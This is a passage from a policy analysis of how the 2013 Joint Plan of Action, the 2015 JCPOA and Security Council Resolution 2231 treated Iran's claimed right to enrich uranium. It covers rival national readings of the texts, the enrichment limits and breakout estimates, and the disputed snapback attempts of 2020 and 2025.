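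| Araghchi: other countries cannot limit the right | "Rights and obligations of parties to the NPT" | Iran accepts "agreed limits" on its programme |

The Americans may have tried and failed to write the condition in Kerry's "whether or not" into the document. Zarif said on Iranian television that they had pressed for two weeks to add "in practice" and "if agreed", and that Iran had kept both phrases out. Araghchi later said the negotiators spent hours on the word "involve" alone.

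Both statements come from MEMRI's translations in *The Geneva Joint Plan Of Action* (Mansharof, Kharrazi and Lahat, 2014). Both men had reason to advertise how hard they had bargained, but the published text is consistent with their story, since no "if agreed" qualifies the programme. When Kerry said in Geneva that the parties "might or might not" decide on enrichment, he reintroduced a doubt that the sentence does not contain.

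The six powers did not all share the American reading. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in Tehran in December that the deal's results included Iran's right to enrich uranium on its soil, according to Tasnim's *Russia Says Geneva Deal Confirms Iran's Enrichment Right*. Tasnim is an Iranian agency and had an interest in reporting this, but Lavrov spoke at a public press conference beside Zarif.

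### Critics in Iran, Israel and Congress

The sharpest attack in Iran came from the newspaper Kayhan, whose editor, Hossein Shariatmadari, was Ali Khamenei's official representative there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is nuclear deal a victory, or deception?* quotes its headline, "America was not trustworthy: Geneva agreement lasted one hour". Shariatmadari wrote that Kerry had betrayed the agreement by denying that it recognised Iran's right. Mehdi Khalaji, in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Leaders Emphasize Limitations of the Nuclear Agreement*, replied that Kerry's denial did not betray the agreement, because the text left room to recognise the right later but did not yet do so.

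Kayhan soon made the opposite complaint as well. Time listed it among the hardline outlets arguing that the West had nowhere conceded Iran's right to enrich. In December its editor, Shariatmadari, told the columnist David Ignatius that Zarif had misled Rouhani and Khamenei by saying the deal guaranteed that right, according to a digest of Ignatius's column, *Iran's Hard-Liners Resist Nuclear Deal*.

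These charges contradict each other. Zarif said the text recognised the right and Kerry said it did not, so only one of them could have misdescribed it. Opponents of the deal could still use either charge, depending on whether they wanted to attack the Americans or the negotiators.

Other conservatives were calmer. Ahmad Tavakoli, a member of parliament, told Time that Western officials were mostly talking to "their own domestic constituencies". Ali Larijani, the speaker, said that the right did not need "such creatures' recognition", according to Tabatabai in the Belfer Center's *The interim deal*. Zarif had made the same argument before the signing, and it was a better defence than claiming victory because nothing Kerry said could refute it.

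Israel objected mainly to Iran's capacity to enrich, not to the word "right". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake", which a reporter quoted to the president's spokesman in the White House's *White House Press Briefing* (2013). The Jerusalem Post explained that Israel opposed any permanent enrichment capacity on the grounds that even a low-level plant leaves a country close to making a weapon. By that reasoning, an enrichment programme is about as dangerous with or without a recognised right, so Kerry's denial offered Israel very little.

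Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador writing for the Jerusalem Center, objected to the vagueness itself and called such confusion part of Iran's way of negotiating. This was only partly fair, since the United States needed the vague wording as much as Iran did.

Members of Congress raised the same practical objection. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Kerry at the December hearing whether Iran would "in practice retain an enrichment program" even if the administration never recognised a right. Kerry answered that it depended on the final agreement and was "not locked in". He was formally correct, but Meehan had answered more plainly the week before.

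Royce thought Iran could not be trusted with the technology at all because verification "can never be foolproof", according to a news report archived by News Sniffer, *Republican Says Iran Deal Should Halt Uranium Enrichment*. Eliot Engel, the committee's senior Democrat, also had "serious reservations", and The Washington Times (2013) reported that several Democrats were sceptical of easing sanctions while Iran's uranium work continued.

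### Sherman on zero enrichment

On 22 February 2014 Wendy Sherman discussed enrichment with journalists in Jerusalem. MEMRI argued that she had confirmed Iran's interpretation that the Geneva document gives it the right to enrich, and that she had called zero enrichment "an unrealistic demand". The word "unrealistic" appears only in MEMRI's summary. In the passages MEMRI quotes, Sherman says that she would prefer zero enrichment and that it is "not likely", but that the United States has "put it as an option on the table".

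She then says that "if they do have a domestic enrichment program", it will be small and closely inspected, and adds, "But we're not there yet." She is forecasting the outcome of a negotiation, without accepting that Iran is entitled to enrich.

Sherman, who led the American team, did support one part of the Iranian account. She now expected, much as Zarif had said, that enrichment would be part of any final deal. Her answer also suggests that Kerry's "might or might not" was meant more for Congress than as a description of what the administration expected. But Meehan had said nearly as much in December, and Burns had taken a similar message to Muscat a year earlier, so Sherman was not revealing a change of position.

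In November, MEMRI had claimed more broadly that the Iranian statements were based on the text and the American ones were not. But MEMRI itself quoted Zarif as saying on 24 November that enrichment to 20% "will continue", which contradicts Iran's commitment in the Joint Plan not to enrich above 5% for six months. The next day he said on television that the 20% work was suspended, so the first quotation may be a slip or a poor translation.

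### Political cover and its price

Rouhani had a personal reason to claim the right. He had led the nuclear talks in 2003, when Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, and hardliners still held it against him. Khalaji describes the right to enrich as the Rouhani administration's "resistance flag", proof for conservatives and the public that it had kept the essence of the programme. In his letter to Khamenei on 24 November, Rouhani named the recognition of Iran's nuclear rights as the deal's achievement.

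Khamenei replied that "the achievement of what you have described" deserved appreciation. He did not repeat the claim about rights, and his wording left Rouhani responsible for the description. Khalaji notes that Khamenei had also approved the 2003 agreement and later denounced it.

The Obama administration needed Congress to hold off new sanctions for six months, and Zarif had said that any new sanctions would end the deal. Persuading Congress to wait would have been much harder if the administration had admitted that Iran had won a right to enrich. The denial also protected the general American position, which the official in Geneva had said applied to every country, "not just Iran".

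Kerry's and Rouhani's statements caused trouble because each was also heard in the other's country. Tabatabai warned that Iranian hardliners were waiting for signs of an American "double game", and that Iranian media were already criticising Kerry's statements as one. In December, in a translation by Mansharof and colleagues, Araghchi complained that American officials were solving their domestic problems "at the expense of the rights of the Iranian nation". By the end of the month, 230 members of parliament had signed a bill that would require enrichment to 60% if the six powers increased sanctions or harmed Iran's nuclear rights.

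It is unclear how much of this distrust the wording caused. Araghchi was also angry about American sanctions measures, and the two sides kept talking, with 20 January proposed as the start date for the interim measures. The clearer problem was that the rival readings carried over into a disagreement about the size of the programme. Meehan had spoken of "a very modest amount of enrichment" tied to Iran's actual needs. On 28 December Ali Akbar Salehi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that fuelling a single power reactor would take 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had about 19,000 at the time.

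## How the 2015 deal put numbers under the wording

The Joint Plan of 2013 was four pages long. The final deal, which Iran and the six powers concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015, runs to 159 pages with its five annexes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. Very little of the extra length concerns rights. E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) changes "mutually defined" to "mutually determined", keeps the phrase "consistent with practical needs", and gives a figure for nearly everything the Joint Plan had left open.

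### The limits on Iran's programme

| Matter named in the Joint Plan | Limit in the 2015 deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Level | No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years |
| Capacity | 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges at Natanz, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Stocks | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Location | Natanz only; no enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years |
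| Scope, including research | Tests with uranium on four newer models only, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |

The periods ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so the ten-year limits were due to end in January 2026 and the fifteen-year limits in January 2031.

The annex also closed the gap that Christopher Ford had found in the Joint Plan's ban on new locations. Iran could install centrifuges or related equipment only at the places the deal specified, whether or not it fed the centrifuges uranium. It could replace a broken IR-1 only with a stored one, after the IAEA confirmed the failure, and could make new IR-1s only if its spares fell to 500. For research on the two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, Iran had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams recombined.

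The phrase "practical needs" gave the negotiators little help in deciding how many centrifuges to allow. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical paper from an American think tank, reported that the Obama administration had opened with 1,500 and had apparently moved to between 4,000 and 6,500 by February 2015. Ali Akbar Salehi had spoken of 50,000. According to Lincy and Milhollin's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (2015), Iran would need about 126,500 IR-1s to fuel the Bushehr reactor itself, or none for as long as Russia supplied the fuel. The agreed 5,060 machines match neither estimate and would have taken 25 years to produce one year's fuel for Bushehr.

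### Breakout time

The American side based its numbers on breakout time, which the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defined as the time Iran would take to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. In April 2015 the White House estimated this time at two to three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). A rough calculation in these units shows how the limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium stock together meant Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

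1. Lincy and Milhollin estimated from production data that each IR-1 delivered about 0.79 SWU a year. For 5,060 machines, this makes about 4,000 SWU a year.
2. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of 90% uranium, as enough for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, that takes about 5,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute.
3. The permitted stock of 300 kg is roughly a quarter of what Iran would need for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association noted. Iran would have to make the other three quarters from natural uranium, at a cost of about 3,750 SWU.
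4. Raising the stock itself to 90% takes about 270 SWU. This scales down Lincy and Milhollin's figure of 955 SWU for 1,053 kg of similar gas.
5. The total is about 4,020 SWU, or one year's output.

The close match is partly luck, because the inputs are round numbers. The calculation also assumes that every centrifuge runs all year at its average output, and that Iran loses no material and no time rearranging cascades built for reactor fuel. It further assumes that Iran's stock is exactly at the limit and entirely in gas form, that Iran has no gas enriched to 20% and no secret plant, and that its surplus centrifuges stay in storage.

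Lincy and Milhollin also arrived at a year, but they assumed a smaller bomb, with a 16 kg core, and no starting stock. These two differences happen to cancel out. With their bomb and the permitted stock, the same centrifuges would need between nine and ten months. If Iran started with 1,053 kg of low-enriched gas, the centrifuges would need only 2.9 months. The cap on the stock therefore mattered at least as much as the cap on centrifuges.

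The most serious dispute was over stored centrifuges. Under the deal, Iran kept its roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, which were several times as powerful as the IR-1, in monitored storage at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that breakout would take seven months if Iran reinstalled them. The Institute's later *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* gives eight months for the same scenario and reports that American officials assumed Iran would not reinstall them. Iran did reinstall such machines fairly quickly after 2018, so the Institute's assumption was probably the better one.

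A year may also have been too short an estimate. *Uranium*, a chapter in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), pointed out that Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium and could not be sure of doing so on schedule. It also expected inspectors to quickly detect an attempt at a declared plant.

The six powers could use breakout time to justify accepting 5,060 centrifuges, without relying on what the NPT allows. A government that denied any right to enrich could defend the number as safe, while Iran could defend it as a temporary limit on the use of its right.

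### How the drafters presented the limits

The 2015 deal repeats the Joint Plan's sentence on Iran's right to nuclear energy with small changes. Iran's full enjoyment of the right depends on successful implementation of the deal, and "in line with" replaces "in conformity with" before the mention of Iran's obligations. The sentence still does not mention enrichment, and under another paragraph, the deal sets no precedent for other states.

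The drafters made a larger change to the promise of equal treatment. In 2013 it was a separate paragraph and applied only after the final step had run "for its full duration". In 2015 they attached it to the sentence on rights and dropped those words. An Iranian reader could now argue that equal treatment began with successful implementation rather than when the last limit expired. This made little practical difference, since each limit had its own end date.

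The drafters also presented the limits as Iran's own decisions, much as the Joint Plan had used the word "voluntary". The enrichment section begins with "Iran's long term plan", which "includes certain agreed limitations", and commits Iran to keep to its "voluntary commitments" in that plan. Iran was to submit the plan to the IAEA, which would confirm every year that Iran was following it. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iranian and American negotiators had bargained intensively over the plan's contents and that the six powers had approved them. Iran could therefore say that it had planned its own programme, while the inspectors had a document to check the programme against.

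The preface goes further towards the Iranian position, stating that the initial limits "will be followed by a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace", to a commercial enrichment programme. The paragraph opens with "Iran envisions", so an American could read all of it as a description of Iranian hopes. But the commercial programme appears in a separate sentence, which says "will be followed" without repeating "Iran envisions". Nobody defined a reasonable pace. In another paragraph, the six powers expected to gain confidence in the programme progressively, but no sentence makes Iran's expansion wait until they have.

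### The expiry dates

Most of the limits on enrichment capacity and research ended after ten years, and those on enrichment level, stockpile and location ended after fifteen. Iran's long-term plan covered what it would do in between. The parties kept the plan confidential until the Associated Press obtained a copy in 2016. The Institute also saw the plan and published its contents section by section.

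From year 11, Iran would take IR-2m or IR-4 machines out of storage to replace the IR-1s. By the end of year 13 it would have between 2,500 and 3,500 of them, depending on how well they worked. If the IR-4 delivered 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could have 3,500, and if it delivered 5 or more, 2,500. Total output at either of those values comes to about 12,500 SWU a year, so the negotiators had fixed the size of the programme without knowing how good the machines would be. But a machine that delivered more than 5 SWU did not reduce the number any further, which gave Iran a reason to make its centrifuges faster.

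The Institute estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. Dividing the 4,020 SWU in the calculation above by 12,500 gives nearly the same answer. For year 15, some contributors to the Belfer Center guide expected two to three months and others a few weeks. After that, the deal set no physical limits on enrichment, though Iran would still be bound by the NPT and by its pledge never to seek nuclear weapons.

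The Belfer Center's *Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal* set out the arguments for and against the April 2015 framework. Supporters replied to critics that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits, or limits that lasted until the Security Council was satisfied with Iran's behaviour. They thought fifteen years was long enough to test Iran's intentions, and that a future US president could then decide whether to accept a larger programme or oppose it.

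Critics asked why a large enrichment programme would be acceptable in ten or fifteen years if it was unacceptable in 2015. They also quoted Hassan Rouhani's boast that, as a negotiator in the 2000s, he had used a temporary restriction to gain time to finish the plant at Esfahan. In *Iran Deal*, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, described the deal as restrictions lifted over time until Iran had a large nuclear industry. On this view, the United States had refused to acknowledge a right to enrich but had agreed to let Iran act as if it had one from a fixed date.

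The critics were right about the practical effect. A president who opposed expansion in 2031 would have had to argue against the preface, and would already have given up the limits that restrained Iran. Their argument is weaker as a claim about rights, because a state can let a restriction lapse without agreeing that the other side was always entitled to be free of it. The future choice that supporters pointed to was also worth less than it sounded, because Iran might be weeks from having enough material for a bomb by the time the president had to make it.

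### The Lausanne fact sheets

On 2 April 2015, three months before the final text, the parties announced a framework in Lausanne, Switzerland. The only agreed text was a short declaration, *Joint Statement by EU High Representative Federica Mogherini and Iranian Foreign Minister* (Mogherini and Zarif, 2015). It provided that Iran's enrichment capacity, level and stockpile "will be limited for specified durations", but gave no figures.

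The White House published detailed figures the same day. The Iranian news agency Fars published a different summary, which it attributed to the Foreign Ministry and which the Belfer Center translated in *Translation of Iranian Fact Sheet on the Nuclear Negotiations*. It is uncertain whether this summary was official. Zarif told parliament afterwards that his ministry would soon release a fact sheet, according to Tasnim's *Iran's Fact Sheet on Lausanne Statement Ready*. MEMRI's *Debate In Iran Over Publication Of Iranian 'Fact Sheet' On Lausanne Talks* (2015) reported that Salehi said later in April that Iran had prepared one but had not published it, because he and Zarif had covered its contents on television. It also noted that the ministry never referred to the Fars version.

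| Matter | American fact sheet | Iranian fact sheet | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the limits | 10 years for capacity; 15 for level, stock and new plants | 10 years | As in the American version |
| Existing stock | Cut from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg | Iran may turn it into fuel or export it in exchange for uranium | 300 kg limit; Iran sells the excess for natural uranium or dilutes it |
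| Fordow | No enrichment; almost two thirds of the machines leave | More than 1,000 machines stay; two cascades operate | 1,044 machines stay; two cascades spin without uranium |
| Newer centrifuges | "Limited" research; no use for production | Research continues on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 | Research on those four, in small numbers |
| American and EU sanctions | Suspended after the IAEA verifies Iran's steps | Revoked immediately on implementation | EU ends its main economic sanctions and the US stops applying its own, both on verification |

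In *What's the Deal?*, the Bipartisan Policy Center found these differences alarming. Some were only differences of emphasis. Both governments described the same plan for Fordow, but the Americans counted the centrifuges that would leave and the Iranians counted those that would stay. Other differences were contradictions, such as limits of ten years in one account and fifteen in the other, and two different rules for the stockpile of enriched uranium. If the parties had signed on that basis, an inspector who found 1,000 kg of enriched uranium at Natanz could not have said whether Iran was breaking the deal, whereas different beliefs about Iran's rights would not have affected the inspector's work.

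The negotiators had until the summer to resolve these conflicts, and they did so by writing exact amounts, dates and procedures into the final text. On sanctions, Abbas Araghchi had called the American word "suspension" a mistake, and Ali Khamenei had demanded that all sanctions end when the deal was signed. The two sides settled on a trade in which the final text does not use "suspend" for the main American and EU measures, but Iran had to carry out its nuclear steps before sanctions relief began.

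The French government had shown journalists a third version, under which Iran could enrich with IR-2m and IR-4 machines after twelve years. The American fact sheet said only that Iran would follow its own plan after year 10. The confidential plan later proved the French roughly right, though it allowed the change two years sooner.

Some of the operative terms were still loosely worded. Iran could make centrifuge parts only in a way "consistent with" its plan, and nobody defined "consistent". By August 2016, the Institute reported, Iran appeared to be making or seeking more parts than it needed for replacements. The parties could take such disputes to a Joint Commission, on which they all sat and which they had empowered to approve specific activities. They had no similar body to rule on Iran's right to enrich and didn't need one.

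### The inspectors' record to 2018

The IAEA checked Iran's conduct against the numbered paragraphs of the annex. In an early report, it found that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had stayed below 300 kg and that Fordow held 1,044 centrifuges but had no nuclear material and was not enriching uranium. In February 2018, the IAEA (2018) again reported that Iran had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, had not enriched uranium above 3.67% and had not exceeded the 300 kg limit. Iran had taken 20 centrifuges from storage during the reporting period, all to replace damaged or failed ones.

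Iran's record was more mixed outside these central limits. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, judged that Iran was largely keeping to the broad restrictions but pressing against some of them. Their judgment is compatible with the IAEA's findings, since a state can stay under every main cap while testing the vaguer provisions.

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the deal. The IAEA's *May 2018 Board Report* (2018), issued on 24 May, repeated the agency's findings on centrifuges, enrichment level and stock. The United States therefore left while Iran was observing the main enrichment limits, and no dispute over their meaning had forced the withdrawal.

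The IAEA (2019) reported in May 2019 that Iran had stayed within the limits on centrifuges at the main plant and on enrichment level for another year. The 2015 deal included Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The IAEA (2024) reports that Iran abandoned its commitments step by step from 8 May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021.

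## How Resolution 2231 ended the suspension demands, and whether they returned in 2025

The Security Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment ended in January 2016 under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal and set out how the demand could return. Neither the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018 nor Iran's own abandonment of it revived the demand. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the procedure for restoring it. They hold that Iran has again been obliged to suspend enrichment since late September 2025, while Iran, Russia and China hold that the obligation has ended permanently.

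### The inspectors' report of January 2016

The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously on 20 July 2015, six days after the Vienna agreement. In the first paragraph of the text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the Council "endorses" the deal and "urges its full implementation". The drafters used the words "Decides, acting under Article 41 of the Charter", the article on measures short of armed force, where they wanted to bind states, but not for the limits on Iranian enrichment. On the usual reading of such verbs, the Council therefore recommended the 3.67% ceiling without ordering Iran to respect it. New Zealand's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, took a broader view, saying that adoption gave the agreement international legal force.

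The endorsement left the suspension demands in place. In paragraph 5 the Council asked the IAEA to report once it had verified that Iran had taken a list of initial steps. Under paragraph 7(a), the provisions of the earlier resolutions "shall be terminated" when the Council received that report. Termination required no further vote, and no member could block it. The paragraph lists the six resolutions from 1696 to 1929 and Resolution 2224 of 2015. The IAEA delivered its report on 16 January 2016, and all the listed provisions ended the same day, according to a report by the Council's facilitator for Resolution 2231, reproduced by Iran Watch.

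The Security Council rarely ends a resolution so easily. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, the law professor Jean Galbraith (2015) traced the difficulty to the Council's voting rule. Substantive decisions, including repeals, need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member can therefore keep a resolution in force by vetoing any attempt to end it, a power that the legal scholar David Caron named the "reverse veto". Resolutions also do not expire unless the Council has written in an end date.

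The suspension demands had no expiry date, and the United States could veto any resolution to end them. Once they ended, however, it would need Russian and Chinese consent to impose them again. Resolution 2231 addressed both problems. Under paragraph 7, the demands would end automatically if Iran took the agreed steps, and under paragraphs 11 and 12, they could return without Russian or Chinese consent.

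### Why termination is not annulment

Resolution 2231 ended Iran's duty to suspend enrichment without conceding that the duty had been unlawful. It works like the repeal of a law, after which earlier breaches still count as breaches, rather than a court ruling that the law was void from the beginning. The provisions end when the Council receives a report, and nothing in the text suggests that they lacked force before then. The preamble recalls all six resolutions without criticism and restates members' duty under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The procedure for bringing the provisions back also implies that they had been valid, since there would be little point in reapplying a void demand.

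The drafters gave no reason for the termination either, so each government could supply its own. Iran's representative, Gholamali Khoshroo, told the Council that the earlier resolutions had unjustifiably punished Iran for trying to exercise its rights. Samantha Power, for the United States, said the sanctions had played an important role in bringing about the agreement. The text is compatible with both Khoshroo's view that the termination corrected an injustice and Power's view that it followed from a successful policy.

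The preamble to Resolution 2231 recalls the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy, in much the same words as four of the resolutions that ordered Iran to stop enriching. That wording is very unlikely to have acquired a new meaning in 2015 just because the order was ending, so deriving a right to enrich from the order's termination requires a further legal argument.

The practical change was still large, because after 16 January 2016 the United States could no longer cite a Council demand that Iran was defying, though it could still deny that Iran had a right to enrich. When Iran exceeded the deal's limits from 2019, it departed from commitments that the Council had endorsed and urged it to keep.

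Resolution 2231 "terminated" the old resolutions, but many accounts describe them as "suspended", including Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Iran could present termination as an end to the matter. But because the provisions could return at any time in the next ten years, the arrangement worked much like a suspension, which suited the Western governments.

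### Enrichment under a standing order to stop

For almost 26 months, from 24 November 2013 to 16 January 2016, Iranian enrichment was subject to two incompatible rules. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, while the Joint Plan allowed it up to 5%. The Council's five permanent members had accepted the Joint Plan, but they had also voted for all six resolutions, according to voting records summarised by the Arms Control Association. Among the other members, Qatar opposed the first resolution, Indonesia abstained on Resolution 1803, and Brazil and Turkey opposed Resolution 1929.

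Only a Security Council vote can amend a Council resolution, so the six governments meeting in Geneva could not do so, even though five of them had vetoes. Iran's duty to suspend enrichment therefore remained, at least on paper. The drafters of Resolution 2231 plainly thought so too, since they would have had no reason to write exemptions from measures that had already lapsed. Paragraph 21 exempted three kinds of work from the old measures: modifying two cascades at Fordow, exporting enriched uranium above 300 kg in exchange for natural uranium, and modernising the Arak reactor.

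These exemptions covered supplies and services that other states might provide. Under paragraph 23, the sanctions committee could also approve further transfers case by case. Neither the exemptions nor paragraph 23 released Iran from its own duty to suspend enrichment. So from July 2015 to January 2016, the Council endorsed a deal that allowed 5,060 working centrifuges while still formally requiring Iran to operate none.

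The contradiction caused little trouble, mainly because the governments that could have used it had agreed not to. New penalties for Iran's enrichment would have needed the consent of all five permanent members, who had just accepted the enrichment. Iran had always called the suspension demand unlawful and did not need a formal waiver. Both sides also expected the contradiction to end once the inspectors issued their report.

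If the old provisions return, they apply "in the same manner as they applied before the adoption" of Resolution 2231. Just before adoption, they formally bound Iran, but every permanent member of the Security Council tolerated enrichment to 5%. An Iranian lawyer could argue that this toleration was part of the manner in which they applied. The argument is weak, because the toleration rested on an interim agreement that has ended, and the phrase more naturally refers to legal force. Iran also has little reason to make this argument while it denies that the provisions returned at all.

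### The snapback procedure and the expiry date

Diplomats call the procedure for restoring the old resolutions "snapback". It has four steps.

1. A "JCPOA participant State", meaning a state taking part in the 2015 deal, notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to "continue in effect the terminations". If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
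3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the provisions of the six resolutions from 1696 to 1929 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
4. At the same moment, several paragraphs of Resolution 2231 end, including the termination in paragraph 7 and the expiry date in paragraph 8.

The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. If the process is completed, the old provisions take effect from the thirtieth day. Under paragraph 14, they do not apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful when signed. Iran's enrichment after January 2016 would not retroactively become a breach of the suspension demands.

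Members vote on a draft that would keep sanctions lifted, so a permanent member's veto, which ordinarily blocks sanctions, would bring them back. The draft also fails if fewer than nine members support it, so the complaining state may not need a veto. This matters for Germany, which can make a complaint but has no permanent seat.

Galbraith classed snapback as a "trigger termination", a clause that lets somebody other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each such clause specifies who may invoke it, by what standard, and how soon it takes effect. The Council had used a few before, but their standards were narrower and the Secretary-General decided whether they had been met. For example, the Council had promised to end certain sanctions on the Taliban once he reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 was apparently the first to give this power to individual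 states, which could use it on the basis of belief alone.

She thought this was lawful, "though with little room to spare". She also thought the complaining state had to hold the belief in good faith, since otherwise the standard would be meaningless. If the state demonstrably lacked that belief, other governments could treat Resolution 2231 as still in force and refuse to restore the sanctions. None of the fifteen Council members raised concerns about the clause in July 2015, and they named no court, committee or official to decide whether a complaint was valid.

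Snapback was available only until the resolution expired, which paragraph 8 sets at "10 years after the JCPOA adoption day". On that date, Resolution 2231's provisions all end, none of the earlier resolutions "shall be applied", and the Council "will have concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue". Under paragraph 9, none of this happens if snapback has already restored the earlier resolutions' provisions.

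The resolution was to expire ten years after Adoption Day, which the deal set at 90 days after the Council's endorsement, so the expiry date was 18 October 2025. The United Nations' summary of the 2015 meeting and a footnote in Galbraith's article mistakenly count the ten years from the adoption of the resolution itself, which gives 20 July 2025. The error was harmless at the time, but by that date the E3's complaint of August 2025 would have come more than five weeks too late.

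### The American attempt of 2020

The Obama administration had told the American public that the United States could use snapback alone. In an August 2015 speech that Galbraith quotes, President Obama said that "America can trigger snapback on our own". The Trump administration tried to trigger it alone on 20 August 2020, more than two years after it left the deal and shortly after the Council rejected its draft resolution to extend an arms embargo on Iran.

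The American case depended on the word "participant". The State Department argued that Resolution 2231 had fixed the list of participants in 2015, that the resolution was a separate instrument from the deal, and that the United States kept its rights under the resolution after it stopped performing the deal. Paragraph 10 gives this argument some support, because it names the United States among the states that it labels "the 'JCPOA participants'" and does not require them to go on participating.

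In *What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, two former American ambassadors, Pickering and Luers (2020), argued against American use of snapback on the ground that a state cannot give up its duties under an agreement and keep the remedy. President Trump had announced in 2018 that he was "terminating United States participation", and his national security adviser, John Bolton, had said that the administration would not use Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". Pickering and Luers added that the United States had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and that its own breach had caused the Iranian conduct it was complaining about.

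Thirteen of the fifteen Council members took much the same view, and only the Dominican Republic sided with the United States. The E3 said that the United States was no longer a participant and that they "cannot therefore support this action". Secretary-General António Guterres did not restore the sanctions machinery, citing uncertainty over whether the process had begun.

The Council never formally ruled on the American notice or adopted a resolution to continue the terminations. If the notice had been valid, the old provisions would therefore have returned automatically that September. They did not return in practice because almost every government acted as though the notice did not exist. This set an awkward precedent for 2025, since it showed that a complaint under paragraph 11 could fail, even with no vote against it, if enough states declined to recognise the complainant.

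### The European complaint of 2025

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had stopped admitting inspectors to them. The British representative later said that more than 60 IAEA reports over six years had documented Iran's nuclear escalation, according to the United Nations transcript *Non-proliferation*. The agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Both the amount and the enrichment level were well above the deal's limits.

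On 19 September the Council rejected the draft that would have kept the old resolutions terminated, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. In Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025), Iran's foreign ministry thanked China, Russia, Algeria and Pakistan for opposing the E3, and South Korea and Guyana for not endorsing them, which indicates that the first four voted for the draft and the other two abstained. On 26 September the Council divided the same way over a Russian and Chinese draft that would have postponed the deadline by six months.

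The thirtieth day was 27 September. The UN Secretariat dates the return of the sanctions to that day and the British government dates it to 28 September, probably because midnight in Greenwich was 8 p.m. on the 27th in New York. The process ended about three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

### Whether the complaint was valid

Iran's simplest objection is that the Council never decided to bring the old resolutions back. Abbas Araghchi, by then foreign minister, made this objection in a letter to the Secretary-General, which Iran's Foreign Ministry reproduced in *Araghchi* (2025). He cited the two September votes as proof that members had reached no consensus. Members did disagree, but paragraph 12 does not require consensus. The old provisions return unless the Council votes to prevent it, and the drafters chose that rule so that a divided Council could not block their return.

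Russia and Iran have a better argument when they say that the E3 had lost the right to invoke snapback. In March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, the Russian representative said that the Western states had "stripped themselves of the right to invoke the snapback by their chronic violations". Araghchi accused the E3 of failing to make up for the American withdrawal and of adding unlawful sanctions of their own. This is close to the charge of unclean hands that Pickering and Luers had made against the United States. The charge is weaker against the E3, who never announced that they were leaving the deal. But the E3 cannot dismiss it by relying on the resolution's text alone, because in 2020 they themselves looked beyond the list of participants in paragraph 10.

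The dispute over procedure is more evenly balanced. Under the deal, a complaining party had to go first to the Joint Commission and other bodies, a process of up to 35 days, before turning to the Council. Galbraith calculated that the two stages together would take at least 65 days. Araghchi says that the E3 bypassed the first stage. The E3 had opened a dispute under the deal in January 2020 and treat that as sufficient. Iran can reply that a complaint left dormant for more than five years is a poor substitute for a new attempt to settle the matter. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Council only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures, which favours the E3. Pickering and Luers had argued that the deal still makes those procedures compulsory, which now helps Iran.

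Iran also defends its conduct after 2019 as a lawful response to the American withdrawal, and it can cite its own statement in the deal about renewed sanctions. But the test in paragraph 11 is whether a participant believes there is significant non-performance, with no exception for a good excuse. Given the IAEA's reports, it would be very hard to show that the E3 did not believe this. Galbraith's ground for refusing to restore the sanctions, that a complaint was made in bad faith, therefore helps Iran little if it concerns only the belief. Iran and Russia need the broader claim that a party in breach may not complain at all.

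| | United States, 2020 | E3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of notice | 20 August | 28 August |
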